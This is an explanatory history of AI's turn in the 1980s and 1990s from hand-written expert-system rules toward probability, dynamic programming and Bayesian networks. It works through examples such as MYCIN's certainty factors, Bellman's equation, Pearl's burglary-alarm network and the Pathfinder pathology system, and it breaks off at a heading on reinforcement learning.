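# How artificial intelligence turned to reinforcement learning, statistics and operations research in the 1990s

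## Artificial intelligence around 1980 and the mathematics of decisions

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that require intelligence in people, such as diagnosing an illness, playing a game or planning a route. Around 1980 most AI researchers built their programs from explicit symbols, rules and logic written by hand, an approach called symbolic AI. Over the next two decades much of the field moved to probability, optimisation and learning from data. Much of the mathematics it adopted was already old and came from statistics, control engineering and operations research, which is the applied mathematics of deciding how best to use limited resources in problems such as scheduling, stock control and routing.

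### Knowledge written by hand

The founders of AI saw the computer as a machine for manipulating symbols, while most of their colleagues saw it as a machine for arithmetic. Newell (1983), himself one of the founders, described this dispute in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* and warned readers that he was a partisan. In the 1950s the usual measure of a computation was the number of multiplications in it, and AI researchers took pride in programs that proved theorems and played games without any. The separation then grew wider. Researchers who described intelligence with continuous variables, including statistical models, worked on pattern recognition and learning and ended up in electrical engineering departments, while those who described it with programs worked on problem solving and ended up in computer science. By 1971 the split was so complete that the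 field's main international conference decided to stop accepting papers on pure pattern recognition.

The historian Thomas Haigh concluded in *Between the Booms*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that the dominant AI approaches from the 1960s to the 1980s "owed nothing whatsoever to statistics or probability". This is accurate for what most AI researchers worked on, but slightly too strong as a general claim, since Haigh himself mentions programs that reported a degree of confidence with their answers.

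Artificial intelligence researchers' best-known product around 1980 was the expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's judgement by applying many if-then rules. *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, gives two standard examples. DENDRAL, developed from 1965 to 1983, proposed structures for organic compounds. MYCIN, developed from 1972 to 1980, diagnosed blood infections, prescribed drugs and explained its reasoning.

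A simplified MYCIN-style rule is "If the organism is rod-shaped, does not hold Gram's stain and grows without oxygen, then it is probably *Bacteroides*." The program represented "probably" with a number called a certainty factor. To test a hypothesis, it looked for rules that supported the hypothesis, then checked each of their conditions using further rules or, if those gave no answer, by asking the doctor. The chain of rules it had used also served as the explanation for its conclusion.

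The rules came from interviews with specialists. A programmer wrote down what the specialist seemed to be doing, ran the program on known cases, took the wrong answers back to the specialist and revised the rules. No step estimated a quantity from data. By the mid-1970s some researchers were announcing a change of paradigm, from programs that searched through many possibilities to programs that relied on a great deal of knowledge. Newell doubted it, because search kept appearing in the knowledge-heavy programs, and where it did not, he thought the problems were very easy for the amount of knowledge supplied.

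### Neats and scruffies

Within symbolic AI, people disagreed about how tidy a theory of intelligence could be. "Neats" wanted one formal theory, usually logic, and a guarantee that the program would draw only valid conclusions and could reach all of them. "Scruffies" used whatever worked. In *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?*, an online exchange among AI researchers, Engelson, Hirst and colleagues (1996) traced the words to a 1981 talk by the Yale psychologist Robert Abelson, who got them from his colleague Roger Schank.

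One contributor, the philosopher Aaron Sloman, remembered the division as partly geographical. In the 1970s people at Stanford tended to use logic, theorem provers and general-purpose methods, while people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tended to think that clean general methods could not work and that each domain needed its own knowledge and tricks. Sloman wanted neat theories but still expected working minds to be scruffy, because checking a large store of beliefs for contradictions takes too much computation, a changing world guarantees mistakes, and a mistake is very hard to root out once it has fed into many stored conclusions.

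The labels "neat" and "scruffy" exaggerate the distance between the two traditions. Poirier (2025), in *Neat Versus Scruffy*, treats them as categories researchers used to sort one another, and the conference paper *Pluralizing Logics* discusses people from both traditions who tried to join the two. More important for what came later, neatness in 1980 generally meant logic, in which a statement is true or false, so a neat could be as far from statistics as any scruffy.

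### Probability, utility and operations research

Statisticians had a different way to reason from evidence. The conditional probability P(A|B) is the probability of A among the cases where B holds. Bayes' rule turns such a probability around, from how likely the evidence is under a hypothesis to how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) P(H) / P(E)

Suppose one in ten machines in a factory is worn, and an alarm sounds on 90% of worn machines and 20% of good ones. Out of 1,000 machines, the alarm sounds on 90 worn ones and 180 good ones. A machine with a sounding alarm therefore has a 90 in 270 chance of being worn, or one in three.

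To decide whether to overhaul the machine by expected utility, a decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds the results, and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose an overhaul costs 5 and leaving a worn machine alone costs 12. With a one-third probability of wear, leaving this machine alone costs 4 on average, so the overhaul is not worthwhile. A second, independent alarm raises the probability of wear to about 0.69 and the expected cost of doing nothing to 8.3, which makes the overhaul worthwhile. The rule "if the alarm sounds, overhaul the machine" does not take into account the share of machines that are worn or the two costs.

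Operations research studied decisions of this sort. By 1980 it was a profession with its own societies and journals, including *Operations Research* and *Management Science*. Much of its mathematics came out of military work. Klein (2007) says tools such as dynamic programming were developed in military decision science between the late 1940s and the 1960s. One centre of this work was the RAND Corporation in California. The mathematician Richard Bellman took a summer job there in 1948 and joined full time in 1952 to develop dynamic programming, according to the *Brief Biography* published by INFORMS, the American society for operations research.

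The two professions also had different ideas of good work. As Newell described the ethos, an engineer was supposed to study a problem, find the best possible solution and then program it. AI researchers wrote heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing, and to an engineer a program full of half-analysed rules looked odd at best. The AI researchers did know of the other profession's work, since "heuristic programming", for a while a name for AI, was chosen partly to match linear programming and dynamic programming.

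### Markov decision processes

Many decisions come in sequences, where a choice now changes the choices available later. The standard model of such sequences is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states s and a set of actions a. Taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s,a), and the process then moves to state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). The reward and the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

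A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its value function gives the expected total future reward from each state under that policy. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 keeps this total finite by multiplying a reward t periods away by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 in every period forever, starting now, is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto note in their textbook *Reinforcement learning* that a state may give little immediate reward and still have a high value because states with high rewards regularly follow it. Good decisions are based on value, which is harder to determine than reward.

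Bellman's way of finding it rests on what he called the principle of optimality. Whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to. The best achievable value V therefore satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s'. The value of a state is thus the highest available total of immediate reward and expected discounted value of the next state. Dynamic programming computes optimal decisions this way, from the values of the states that can follow.

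### A machine that wears out

For example, a machine may be either Good or Worn, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. A Good machine always runs and earns 10 each period. It stays Good with probability 0.8 and otherwise becomes Worn. A Worn machine can be either run or repaired. Running it earns 4 and leaves it Worn. Repairing it costs 5, earns nothing that period and makes it Good.

Judged by the next reward alone, repair is a bad idea, since it swaps a gain of 4 for a loss of 5. To judge it properly, suppose the owner always repairs a Worn machine. Then:

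V(Good) = 10 + 0.9 × [0.8 V(Good) + 0.2 V(Worn)]

V(Worn) = −5 + 0.9 V(Good)

Substituting the second line into the first gives V(Good) = 9.1 + 0.882 V(Good), so V(Good) = 9.1/0.118, or about 77.1, and V(Worn) is about 64.4. An owner who never repairs a Worn machine gets 4 per period forever, which is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40.

The Bellman equation also requires comparing immediate repair with running the Worn machine for one more period and then repairing it. Waiting is worth 4 + 0.9 × 64.4, or about 62.0, which is less than the 64.4 from repairing immediately, so immediate repair is optimal.

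Repair is not worthwhile if it costs more than about 15.3. It is also not worthwhile if γ is below about 0.68, because the owner then values future gains too little for them to cover the cost of the repair.

### Value iteration and the curse of dimensionality

With two states, a little algebra is enough to find the values. Value iteration is a method that a computer can carry out for any number of states. It starts with a guess for the value of every state, such as zero. It then puts these guesses into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to get new values, and repeats the process with those. One pass over all the states is called a sweep.

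| Sweep | V(Good) | Worn, if run | Worn, if repaired | Better choice when Worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.0 | −5.0 | run |
| 2 | 17.9 | 7.6 | 4.0 | run |
| 3 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 11.1 | repair |
| 4 | 29.5 | 14.0 | 16.8 | repair |
| Limit | 77.1 | 62.0 | 64.4 | repair |

After n sweeps the table holds the best total for an owner with n periods left. The owner needs at least three periods to earn back the cost of a repair. Each sweep multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ, so the values converge from any first guess. Here it takes 63 sweeps to bring both values within 0.1 of the limit, but the right policy appears by the third.

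The trouble is that the number of states rises exponentially with the number of variables that describe them, which Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. A workshop with ten such machines has 2 to the power 10, or 1,024, joint states, and one with thirty has more than a billion. Barto (2019) writes in his retrospective essay *Reinforcement Learning* that backgammon has about 10 to the power 20 states, and that by his group's rough estimate the fastest computers of the early 1990s would have needed over 1,000 years for a single sweep.

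Dynamic programming in this form also requires knowing every reward and every transition probability in advance. Bellman and his co-author Stuart Dreyfus assumed these were known, as the computer scientist Chris Watkins points out in *Turing Award 2025*. That may be reasonable for a stock of spare parts with years of records, but a robot in an unfamiliar building doesn't have this information.

### Samuel and Bellman

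While Bellman was working on dynamic programming, Arthur Samuel at IBM was teaching a computer to play checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel estimated that exploring every line of play would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices. The program therefore looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a polynomial, a weighted sum of features such as the advantage in pieces.

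The program then worked backwards through the tree of moves, giving each position the score of the best position that could follow it, on the assumption that the program would maximise the score and the opponent would minimise it. The resulting score for the current position replaced the old estimate. When the program stored such positions, its effective search depth grew over many games. If a search three moves deep reached a stored position that had itself been scored by a search three moves deep, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. Samuel also reduced each score slightly at every step back, as a discount factor does, so that the program would prefer a quick win to a slow one.

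After eight to ten hours of machine play, the program could beat its author. Later accounts overstated its strength. According to *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Robert Nealey became Connecticut state champion only in 1966, four years after his game against the program, but *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* repeats the story that the program defeated the state champion in 1961.

Samuel's backing-up step is a step of dynamic programming. Barto, who helped to found modern reinforcement learning (learning a policy by trial and error from a reward signal), called this the most surprising connection he came across. He was even more surprised that Samuel and Bellman seemed not to know of each other's work, and he reported finding no reference in either man's publications to the other's work.

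There is at least one. Bellman (1964), in *On the Application of Dynamic Programming to the Determination of Optimal Play*, turned to chess and checkers himself. The published version of 1965, which Haworth (2020), in *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables*, reproduced as a supplement, cites Samuel's paper in its opening lines, and Bellman there calls the checkers program the most successful game player so far. Let f(p) be 1, 0 or −1 according to whether White wins, draws or loses from position p. Bellman wrote:

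f(p) = max over White's moves of min over Black's replies of f(the position that results)

This is Samuel's rule, with the true result of the game in place of an estimated score. Bellman called the equation computationally useless for the whole of chess because of the "dimensionality barrier". He proposed solving king-and-pawn endings exactly by splitting them at the irreversible moves into groups of at most 4,096 positions. He did not mention that Samuel's program was already backing up values, and he showed no interest in its ability to learn. The citation shows that Barto was wrong on the detail, but it fits his explanation that early AI had too little to do with control engineering and operations research for anyone to notice the connection.

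Haigh observes that AI textbooks did not discuss operations research or economics before the 1990s, although both fields shared AI's interest in search and optimisation. Barto recalls that AI researchers who noticed dynamic programming mostly dismissed it as a recursive way of writing breadth-first search, and he cites Nils Nilsson's 1971 textbook for that view. Breadth-first search examines everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on.

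This description leaves out how much computation value iteration saves by storing the value of each state and using it again wherever that state recurs. In the machine example, two things can happen next from either state, so a plan for twenty periods has 2 to the power 20 branches, just over a million. Value iteration covers the same twenty periods with forty updates.

The algorithm also usually works backwards from the last decision to the first, so it looked irrelevant to learning from experience, which proceeds forwards in time. Samuel's program had avoided this problem in the 1950s by playing many games and correcting each estimate using a later one. This idea returned in the 1980s as temporal-difference learning.

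## The dispute over probability in expert systems, 1984 to 1992

Expert systems had to draw conclusions from uncertain evidence. Most people who built them in the early 1980s rejected Bayes' rule, which had offered a way to do this for two centuries. David Heckerman joined Stanford's AI programme at that time, after six years of physics. Heckerman recalls in the memoir *Heckerthoughts* (2023) that teachers there said very clearly that probability was not a good measure of uncertainty and that MYCIN's certainty factors were better.

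### Too many numbers

The main objection to probability was practical. Wise and Henrion give the arithmetic in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (1985). If a problem involves m true-or-false statements, they can combine in 2ᵐ ways. A full description needs a probability for every combination, which takes 2ᵐ − 1 numbers because the probabilities must sum to 1. Twenty statements need 1,048,575 numbers. No specialist could estimate that many, and a program would have to add up a large share of them to find the probability of a single disease.

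A builder could get by with far fewer numbers by assuming conditional independence, meaning that among patients with the same disease, one finding doesn't make another more or less likely. But fever and chills tend to occur together whatever the disease. Suppose each on its own multiplies the odds of an infection by 9. A program that treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 81, though the right figure may be little more than 9. Critics concluded that programs could not use probability without such assumptions, which made their answers wrong.

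### Certainty factors, belief functions and fuzzy sets

MYCIN's designers attached a certainty factor between −1 and 1 to each rule. A factor of 1 meant that the evidence proved the hypothesis, −1 that it disproved it, and 0 that it had no bearing. The factor measured a change in belief, not the resulting belief. When two rules supported the same hypothesis with factors a and b, MYCIN combined them into a + b − ab, so 0.8 and 0.8 gave 0.96. When one conclusion supported another, the program multiplied the factors along the chain. A programmer could add a rule without revising the others, because its factor did not depend on other evidence.

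Dempster-Shafer theory, named after the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, distinguishes a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence. Wise and Henrion repeat an example of Shafer's in which Fred reports that the streets are not icy. Fred speaks carefully 80% of the time and otherwise says whatever comes to mind. The theory assigns a belief of 0.8 to "not icy" and 0 to "icy", and leaves the remaining 0.2 uncommitted, since a careless answer is no evidence either way. A Bayesian would also need a prior probability of ice and the chance that a careless answer happens to be right.

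If a second, independent informant with the same habits agrees with Fred, Dempster's rule for combining evidence raises the belief to 0.96, because both are careless only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the time. If the second informant contradicts Fred, they cannot both be speaking carefully, so the rule discards that case, which has a weight of 0.64, and rescales the remaining 0.36 to total 1. Each answer then gets 0.44, and 0.11 stays uncommitted. Letting belief attach to any set of possibilities makes the counting problem worse. Five true-or-false statements have 32 combinations, which form more than four billion sets.

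Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy set theory deals with vague words. A man of 48 inches belongs to the set of tall men to degree 0, a man of 84 inches to degree 1, and men of heights in between to an intermediate degree. For "tall and strong" the theory takes the smaller of the two degrees, and for "tall or strong" the larger. Vagueness differs from ignorance, because we can know a man's exact height and still be unsure whether to call him tall. Many builders of expert systems, however, used fuzzy degrees to express doubt about facts. Wise and Henrion point out that, for this use, taking the smaller number is correct only if the two statements are as strongly correlated as possible. If two independent statements each have a probability of 0.5, the probability that both are true is 0.25, but the fuzzy rule gives 0.5.

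### The defence of probability

Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Peter Cheeseman of the research institute SRI International started an open debate at the American AI association's 1984 conference, according to Heckerman. Supporters of probability then set up their own meeting because, as Simon Parsons put it in The Knowledge Engineering Review, they felt that the rest of the field was not giving them a fair hearing. The meeting took place in Los Angeles on 14–16 August 1985 and grew into the annual conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. ML Anthology's *UAI 1985* lists 37 papers from the meeting, where opponents of probability also spoke.

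Cheeseman argued in *In Defense of Probability* (1985) that most of the objections came from the idea that a probability must be a frequency. If a probability instead measures belief given particular evidence, a doctor can state one without records of identical patients. Where information is missing, Cheeseman recommended maximum entropy, which means choosing probabilities that spread uncertainty as evenly as the known facts allow. Assuming conditional independence is the most common special case, and later data can show where that assumption fails.

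The paper also addresses a puzzle that had led MYCIN's designers away from probability. A specialist agreed that three observations supported *Streptococcus* to degree 0.7, but would not accept that they supported the other possibilities to degree 0.3. Cheeseman replied that the puzzle leaves out the prior probability. If the probability of *Streptococcus* rises from 0.01 to 0.7, its odds increase 231-fold, while the probability of the other possibilities falls from 0.99 to 0.3, so the same evidence counts heavily against them. The designers had read the specialist's number as a degree of belief when it described a change in belief.

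Cheeseman partly agreed with those who wanted two numbers, one for belief and one for its reliability. If a box prints decimal digits, the probability that the next digit is 7 is 0.1 before anyone has seen a digit, and still 0.1 after 10,000 digits in which each has appeared equally often. That number is enough for a bet on the next digit, but a person deciding whether to pay for more observations also needs to know how far the estimate might move. A probability distribution over the probability can express this.

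Cheeseman was less convincing on where prior probabilities come from. Spreading belief evenly requires deciding what to spread it over. For a ship lost in the Atlantic, assigning equal probability to equal areas gives a different answer from assigning equal probability to equal intervals of latitude. Cheeseman thought that knowledge of the physical situation settles such choices, but admitted that each complex case needs careful analysis.

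At the Los Angeles meeting, John Fox (1985) of the Imperial Cancer Research Fund objected to the attempt to build precise models. He gave "claiming a breakthrough in cancer is unwise" as an example of knowledge that guides decisions, though any formal version would have to define "breakthrough". Fox proposed logical rules for terms such as "possible", "plausible" and "probable" that required few assumptions. Cheeseman objected that non-numerical schemes can identify the most likely option but cannot show when even that option is improbable, which someone who is free to do nothing needs to know.

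### Cox's argument and its premises

Cheeseman also claimed that there was no sound alternative to probability. He based this claim on a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox had published in 1946, which derived the rules of probability from a few requirements for degrees of belief. The notation b(x|y) means the degree of belief in x given that y is true.

Cox assumed that a single real number can express any degree of belief. This assumption excludes Dempster-Shafer theory, which keeps the support for a statement separate from the support for its negation. Joseph Halpern observes in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* that the assumption also makes any two beliefs comparable, however unrelated.

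The next premise is that the belief in "x and y" depends only on the belief in y and the belief in x given y, through some function F:

b(x and y) = F( b(x|y), b(y) )

The belief in three statements together can be built up in two ways, and both must give the same result, so F(p, F(q, r)) = F(F(p, q), r). The mathematician János Aczél proved that any continuous function with this property that increases in both arguments is multiplication on a different scale. After rescaling, the premise becomes the product rule, P(x and y) = P(x|y) P(y), from which Bayes' rule follows.

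The last premise is that the belief in "not x" depends only on the belief in x. Together with the product rule, it leads to P(not x) = 1 − P(x). According to *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017), the philosopher Mark Colyvan objects that Cox assumes here that every statement is either true or false. A fuzzy logician would deny that "Bill is tall" has to be one or the other.

The technical conditions on F also matter. Halpern cites an example by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade in which F takes the smaller of two numbers, as fuzzy logic does. This example satisfies the premises about "and" and "not" but is not equivalent to probability. Only a technical condition rules it out, such as Cox's requirement that F be twice differentiable or the requirement in later proofs that F be strictly increasing.

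Halpern's *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999) found another gap in Cox's argument, long after the theorem had influenced AI. The argument shows that F has the required property only for values that actual beliefs take. Finitely many statements give only finitely many such values, and Halpern constructed a smooth F that fits all of them but does not reduce to probability. One repair is to add irrelevant events, such as any number of coin tosses, until the values fill the scale. *The Inference Framework* (2022) replies that beliefs about a finite set of statements can still lie on a continuous scale. Halpern's counterexample already uses such a scale, so the reply works only if F must also have the required property for values that no statement has.

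The theorem therefore applies to anyone who uses one number per belief and accepts Cox's rules for combining them, but not to Shafer. A separate argument, based on betting, needs fewer such assumptions. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it does not, loses 20 cents either way. Neither argument helps a programmer much. Ernest Davis points out in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* that such theorems establish that some probabilistic model exists, but not that a useful one does.

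### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

Heckerman found a more direct reply to MYCIN's defenders in early 1985, as a teaching assistant for Edward Shortliffe, who had invented certainty factors. Listening to Shortliffe explain them, Heckerman wondered whether they were probabilities on another scale. The likelihood ratio of a finding E for a hypothesis H is

λ = P(E|H) / P(E|not H)

and Bayes' rule in terms of odds is simply: new odds = λ × old odds. The ratio runs from 0 to infinity, with 1 for an irrelevant finding. To fit it into MYCIN's range, Heckerman tried

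CF = (λ − 1) / (λ + 1)

A finding nine times as common with the disease as without it has λ = 9, so its CF is 8/10, or 0.8. Two such findings, if independent, have a joint λ of 81 and a CF of 80/82, or 0.976. MYCIN's rule for combining them gives 0.96. In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), Heckerman showed that the two methods generally give results this close.

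The new definition also removed a fault in the old one, which made the result depend on the order of the evidence. Shortliffe and his colleague Bruce Buchanan had defined a positive factor as the fraction of the gap between the current probability and 1 that the evidence closes, and a negative one as the fraction of the gap down to 0. If the probability starts at 0.4, a factor of 0.7 raises it to 0.82, and a factor of −0.5 then lowers it to 0.41. In the opposite order, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. With likelihood ratios, the same two factors give 0.56 in either order.

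Heckerman proved that any measure meeting the designers' requirements must be an increasing function of λ. One of the many such functions, CF = 1 − 1/λ for supporting evidence, exactly reproduces MYCIN's rule for combining findings. On that scale, a factor of 0.8 means λ = 5, and two such findings give λ = 25 and a factor of 0.96. The small difference from the first scale's 0.976 depends on what a specialist means by 0.8, and MYCIN's interviewers had asked only vague questions, such as how strongly E confirms H. Heckerman suggested asking the specialist to imagine even odds and then state the probability after seeing the finding. An answer of 0.9 corresponds to a factor of 0.8 on the first scale.

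The analysis uncovered hidden assumptions in MYCIN's combination rule, which was awkward for the system's defenders. The rule is valid only if findings are independent both among patients with the disease and among those without it. When there are three or more competing diseases, the patients without one disease are a mixture of patients with the others, and findings are normally not independent in that group. MYCIN's designers had rejected probability partly because of its independence assumptions, but their own method required stricter ones than a probabilistic model needed.

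Heckerman could find no probabilistic meaning for MYCIN's rule for chains of inference. For example, liking solo backpacking might count against being an extrovert, with a factor of −0.5, and being an extrovert might count towards doing social work, with a factor of 0.4. MYCIN draws no conclusion about social work from the backpacking, because it drops evidence against the intermediate step. If not being an extrovert counts against social work with a factor of −0.4, the correct factor for the chain is −0.2.

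At the same meeting, Benjamin Grosof's *Evidential Confirmation as Transformed Probability* (1985) extended the equivalence to a special case of Dempster's rule in which no belief is left uncommitted. By then both leading numerical alternatives to probability overlapped with it, though the general form of Dempster-Shafer theory remained distinct.

### Bayesian networks

Pearl reduced the number of probabilities needed, which these results had not done, by changing what the specialist has to supply. *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (1986) starts from the observation that people hesitate to give numerical estimates but readily say whether one thing directly influences another.

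A Bayesian network for variables X₁, …, Xₙ consists of a directed graph without cycles, which has one node for each variable, and a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. The joint probability of any set of values is the product of the table entries:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The missing arrows represent independence assumptions. Given its parents, each variable is independent of all others that are not its descendants. The builder can thus assume independence only where it is plausible. Any set of valid tables yields a consistent joint distribution, so a specialist can fill in each table without checking it against the others.

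In 1988 the statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter used a small network for a chest clinic as an example. In it, a visit to Asia raises the risk of tuberculosis, and smoking raises the risks of lung cancer and bronchitis. Another variable records whether the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer. It influences the X-ray result and, along with bronchitis, breathlessness. The network needs 18 probabilities for its eight yes-or-no variables, compared with 255 without any assumptions about how the variables depend on each other.

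MYCIN's rules had pointed from symptom to disease. Pearl preferred arrows from cause to effect, because people judge the probability of an effect given its cause more reliably and the graph is usually simpler. If a detector goes off when any of several coins shows heads, arrows from the coins to the detector are enough. If the graph starts with the detector instead, each coin needs an arrow from the detector and from every earlier coin.

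Causal arrows also capture a pattern that rules handle badly. In Pearl's example, a Mr Holmes hears that the burglar alarm at home is sounding, and then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set it off. Suppose that on any night a burglary and an earthquake each have a probability of 0.01, independently. The alarm sounds with probability 0.9 after a burglary alone, 0.5 after an earthquake alone, 0.95 after both and 0.001 after neither. Over a million nights:

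| Burglary | Earthquake | Nights | Nights with alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 100 | 95 |
| yes | no | 9,900 | 8,910 |
| no | yes | 9,900 | 4,950 |
| no | no | 980,100 | 980 |

The alarm sounds on 14,935 nights, 9,005 of them with a burglary, so the alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 1% to 60%. Once Holmes knows of the earthquake, only the first and third rows apply, and the probability falls to 95 in 5,045, or 1.9%, because the earthquake explains the alarm away. If Holmes had no report of an alarm, learning of an earthquake would not change the probability of a burglary. A program with the rules "if earthquake, then alarm" and "if alarm, then burglary" could chain them and treat the earthquake as evidence of a burglary.

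### Computing with a network

Pearl wanted each node to update its belief using only messages from its neighbours. In a tree-shaped network, evidence about a variable B arrives from above through its parent and from below through its children. B receives a list of numbers for its parent's values and multiplies it by the table linking the two to predict the probabilities of its own values. From each child, B receives a list showing how likely the evidence arriving through that child is for each value of B. Multiplying the predicted probabilities by the children's lists, value by value, and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives B's updated belief.

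Pearl's example has three murder suspects, and the testimony so far gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 of being the killer. There is a 0.8 probability that the killer was the last to hold the weapon, and a 0.1 probability for each of the other two suspects. The predicted probabilities for the last holder are 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17. A laboratory examines the fingerprints and reports likelihoods of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 for the three suspects. Multiplying these by the predicted probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.74, 0.14 and 0.12 for the last holder. The message sent up to the "killer" node is the average of the laboratory's likelihoods for each possible killer, weighted by the 0.8 and 0.1 probabilities of who held the weapon last. These averages are 0.75, 0.61 and 0.54, and they raise the probability that the first suspect is the killer from 0.8 to 0.84.

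When a node sends a message to a neighbour, it leaves out whatever that neighbour sent it, so no evidence is counted twice. New information crosses the network once, in time proportional to the longest path, and then the updating stops. Pearl extended the method to nodes with several parents, provided no two nodes are connected by more than one path. In a network with loops, messages can circulate indefinitely, and the resulting probabilities may settle on wrong values or never settle.

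Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter solved this in 1988 by turning the network into a tree of groups of variables. Their method first links any two parents of the same child and drops the arrows. In the chest clinic example, this links tuberculosis to cancer, and "tuberculosis or cancer" to bronchitis. The method then adds shortcuts until every loop of four or more variables has one. The loop through smoking, cancer, "tuberculosis or cancer" and bronchitis gets one between cancer and bronchitis.

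The variables now form six overlapping groups of at most three, and within each group every variable is linked to every other. The method arranges the groups in a tree so that a variable shared by two groups also appears in every group between them. Each group has a table, and the method multiplies each of the network's original tables into the table of one group that contains all its variables. In the form that became standard, a group then sums out the variables that its neighbour lacks and passes the result to that neighbour, first towards one chosen group and then back outwards. Afterwards each group's table holds the correct probabilities for its own variables. The six group tables have 40 entries in total, against 256 for the full joint distribution.

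The amount of computation depends on the size of the largest group. Three yes-or-no variables need a table of 8 entries, but thirty need more than a billion, and a densely connected network can force groups of that size. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the large class NP, so an algorithm that avoids this difficulty in every case is unlikely to exist. His proof turns any logical formula of a standard type into a network. Each logical variable becomes a node that is true with probability ½, each clause becomes a node that is true when at least one of its terms is, and the final nodes check whether all the clauses are true. If k of the 2ⁿ possible assignments to the formula's n variables satisfy it, the last node is true with probability k/2ⁿ. Finding out whether this probability is above zero therefore settles whether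 the formula can be satisfied, a problem for which nobody knows a fast general method.

The early critics had therefore been right about the worst case. Researchers looked for networks whose structure made the problem easier. One common device was the noisy-OR, which the burglary example above used without naming it. In a noisy-OR, each cause independently has some chance of producing the effect, so a node with k causes needs about k numbers instead of 2ᵏ. For networks that remained too hard, researchers turned to random sampling. Pearl had already described a method that repeatedly draws a random value for each node, given the current values of the nodes around it. The long-run frequencies approach the right probabilities, though often slowly. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteed approximation is NP-hard too, so sampling is not guaranteed to work quickly on every network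 either.

### Influence diagrams

Holmes needs more than a probability to decide whether to drive home. Ronald Howard and James Matheson had developed a graph for such decisions, called an influence diagram. They worked in decision analysis, the branch of operations research that applies expected utility to practical choices. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with added square nodes for decisions and a value node that gives the utility of each outcome. Arrows into a decision show what the decision-maker will know when making it.

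In Holmes's case, the arrows into "go home" come from the alarm and the radio report, and the value depends on whether he goes home and whether there is a burglary. Suppose the trip costs 50 and prevents a loss of 1,000 if there is a burglary. If Holmes knows only about the alarm, the expected loss from staying at work is about 603, so he should go home. After he hears about the earthquake, that expected loss falls to about 19, so he should stay.

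In Heckerman's account, the diagrams helped lead to Bayesian networks. He traces the diagrams to PROSPECTOR, an expert system for mineral exploration whose rules used likelihood ratios. Peter Hart, one of its designers, showed it to Howard and Matheson, who drew on it for their diagrams, and Pearl began work on networks after hearing Howard speak. Pearl himself, in a passage Nils Nilsson quotes in *Questions and Answers*, credits a 1976 paper by the psychologist David Rumelhart on how readers combine expectations with the letters on the page. The two accounts are compatible, and both place the origin of the idea partly outside symbolic AI.

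### Pathfinder

In 1984, critics could still say that nobody had built a successful probabilistic expert system. That year Bharat Nathwani, a surgical pathologist, came to Stanford with a plan for a program to help colleagues diagnose lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope. Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and others built a first version of the program, called Pathfinder, within about a year. It assumed that all findings were independent given the disease. They knew this was false, but by Heckerman's account the program worked well.

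Nathwani and Heckerman then wanted to cover over 60 diseases and over 100 findings and include the important dependencies. Even without the dependencies, Nathwani would have had to estimate almost 10,000 probabilities. Heckerman noticed that Nathwani found it hard to judge how a finding separated all the diseases at once, but easy to say which findings separated two similar ones. In Heckerman's program, Nathwani could connect pairs of similar diseases and draw a small Bayesian network for each pair. The program combined these into one network for the whole field. This relied on the assumption that a patient has only one of the diseases in a given piece of tissue, which is reasonable in surgical pathology but not in general medicine.

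For each finding, Nathwani grouped together the diseases that the finding did not help to tell apart, and gave one set of probabilities for each group. If a finding divided 60 diseases into three groups, Nathwani needed to give only three sets of probabilities instead of 60. The specialist's knowledge still came from interviews, as in MYCIN, but each number now had a definite meaning that someone could check against cases.

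In 1992 Heckerman and Nathwani published a comparison of the two versions on 53 cases that other doctors had referred to a specialist. On a scale from 0 to 10, expert ratings of the diagnoses averaged 7.9 for the version that assumed independence and 8.9 for the Bayesian network. The dependencies were worth modelling, but the simple version's score shows that a false independence assumption could do less damage than critics had feared. An earlier test within the project had found that simple Bayesian updating gave better diagnoses than methods based on certainty factors and Dempster-Shafer theory. Heckerman, Nathwani and Horvitz founded a company to sell such systems for other tissues, and a second company, Knowledge Industries, applied the same techniques to diagnosis in general. Microsoft later hired Heckerman, Horvitz and their partner Jack Breese from Knowledge Industries.

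## Trial-and-error learning becomes dynamic programming, 1983 to 1995

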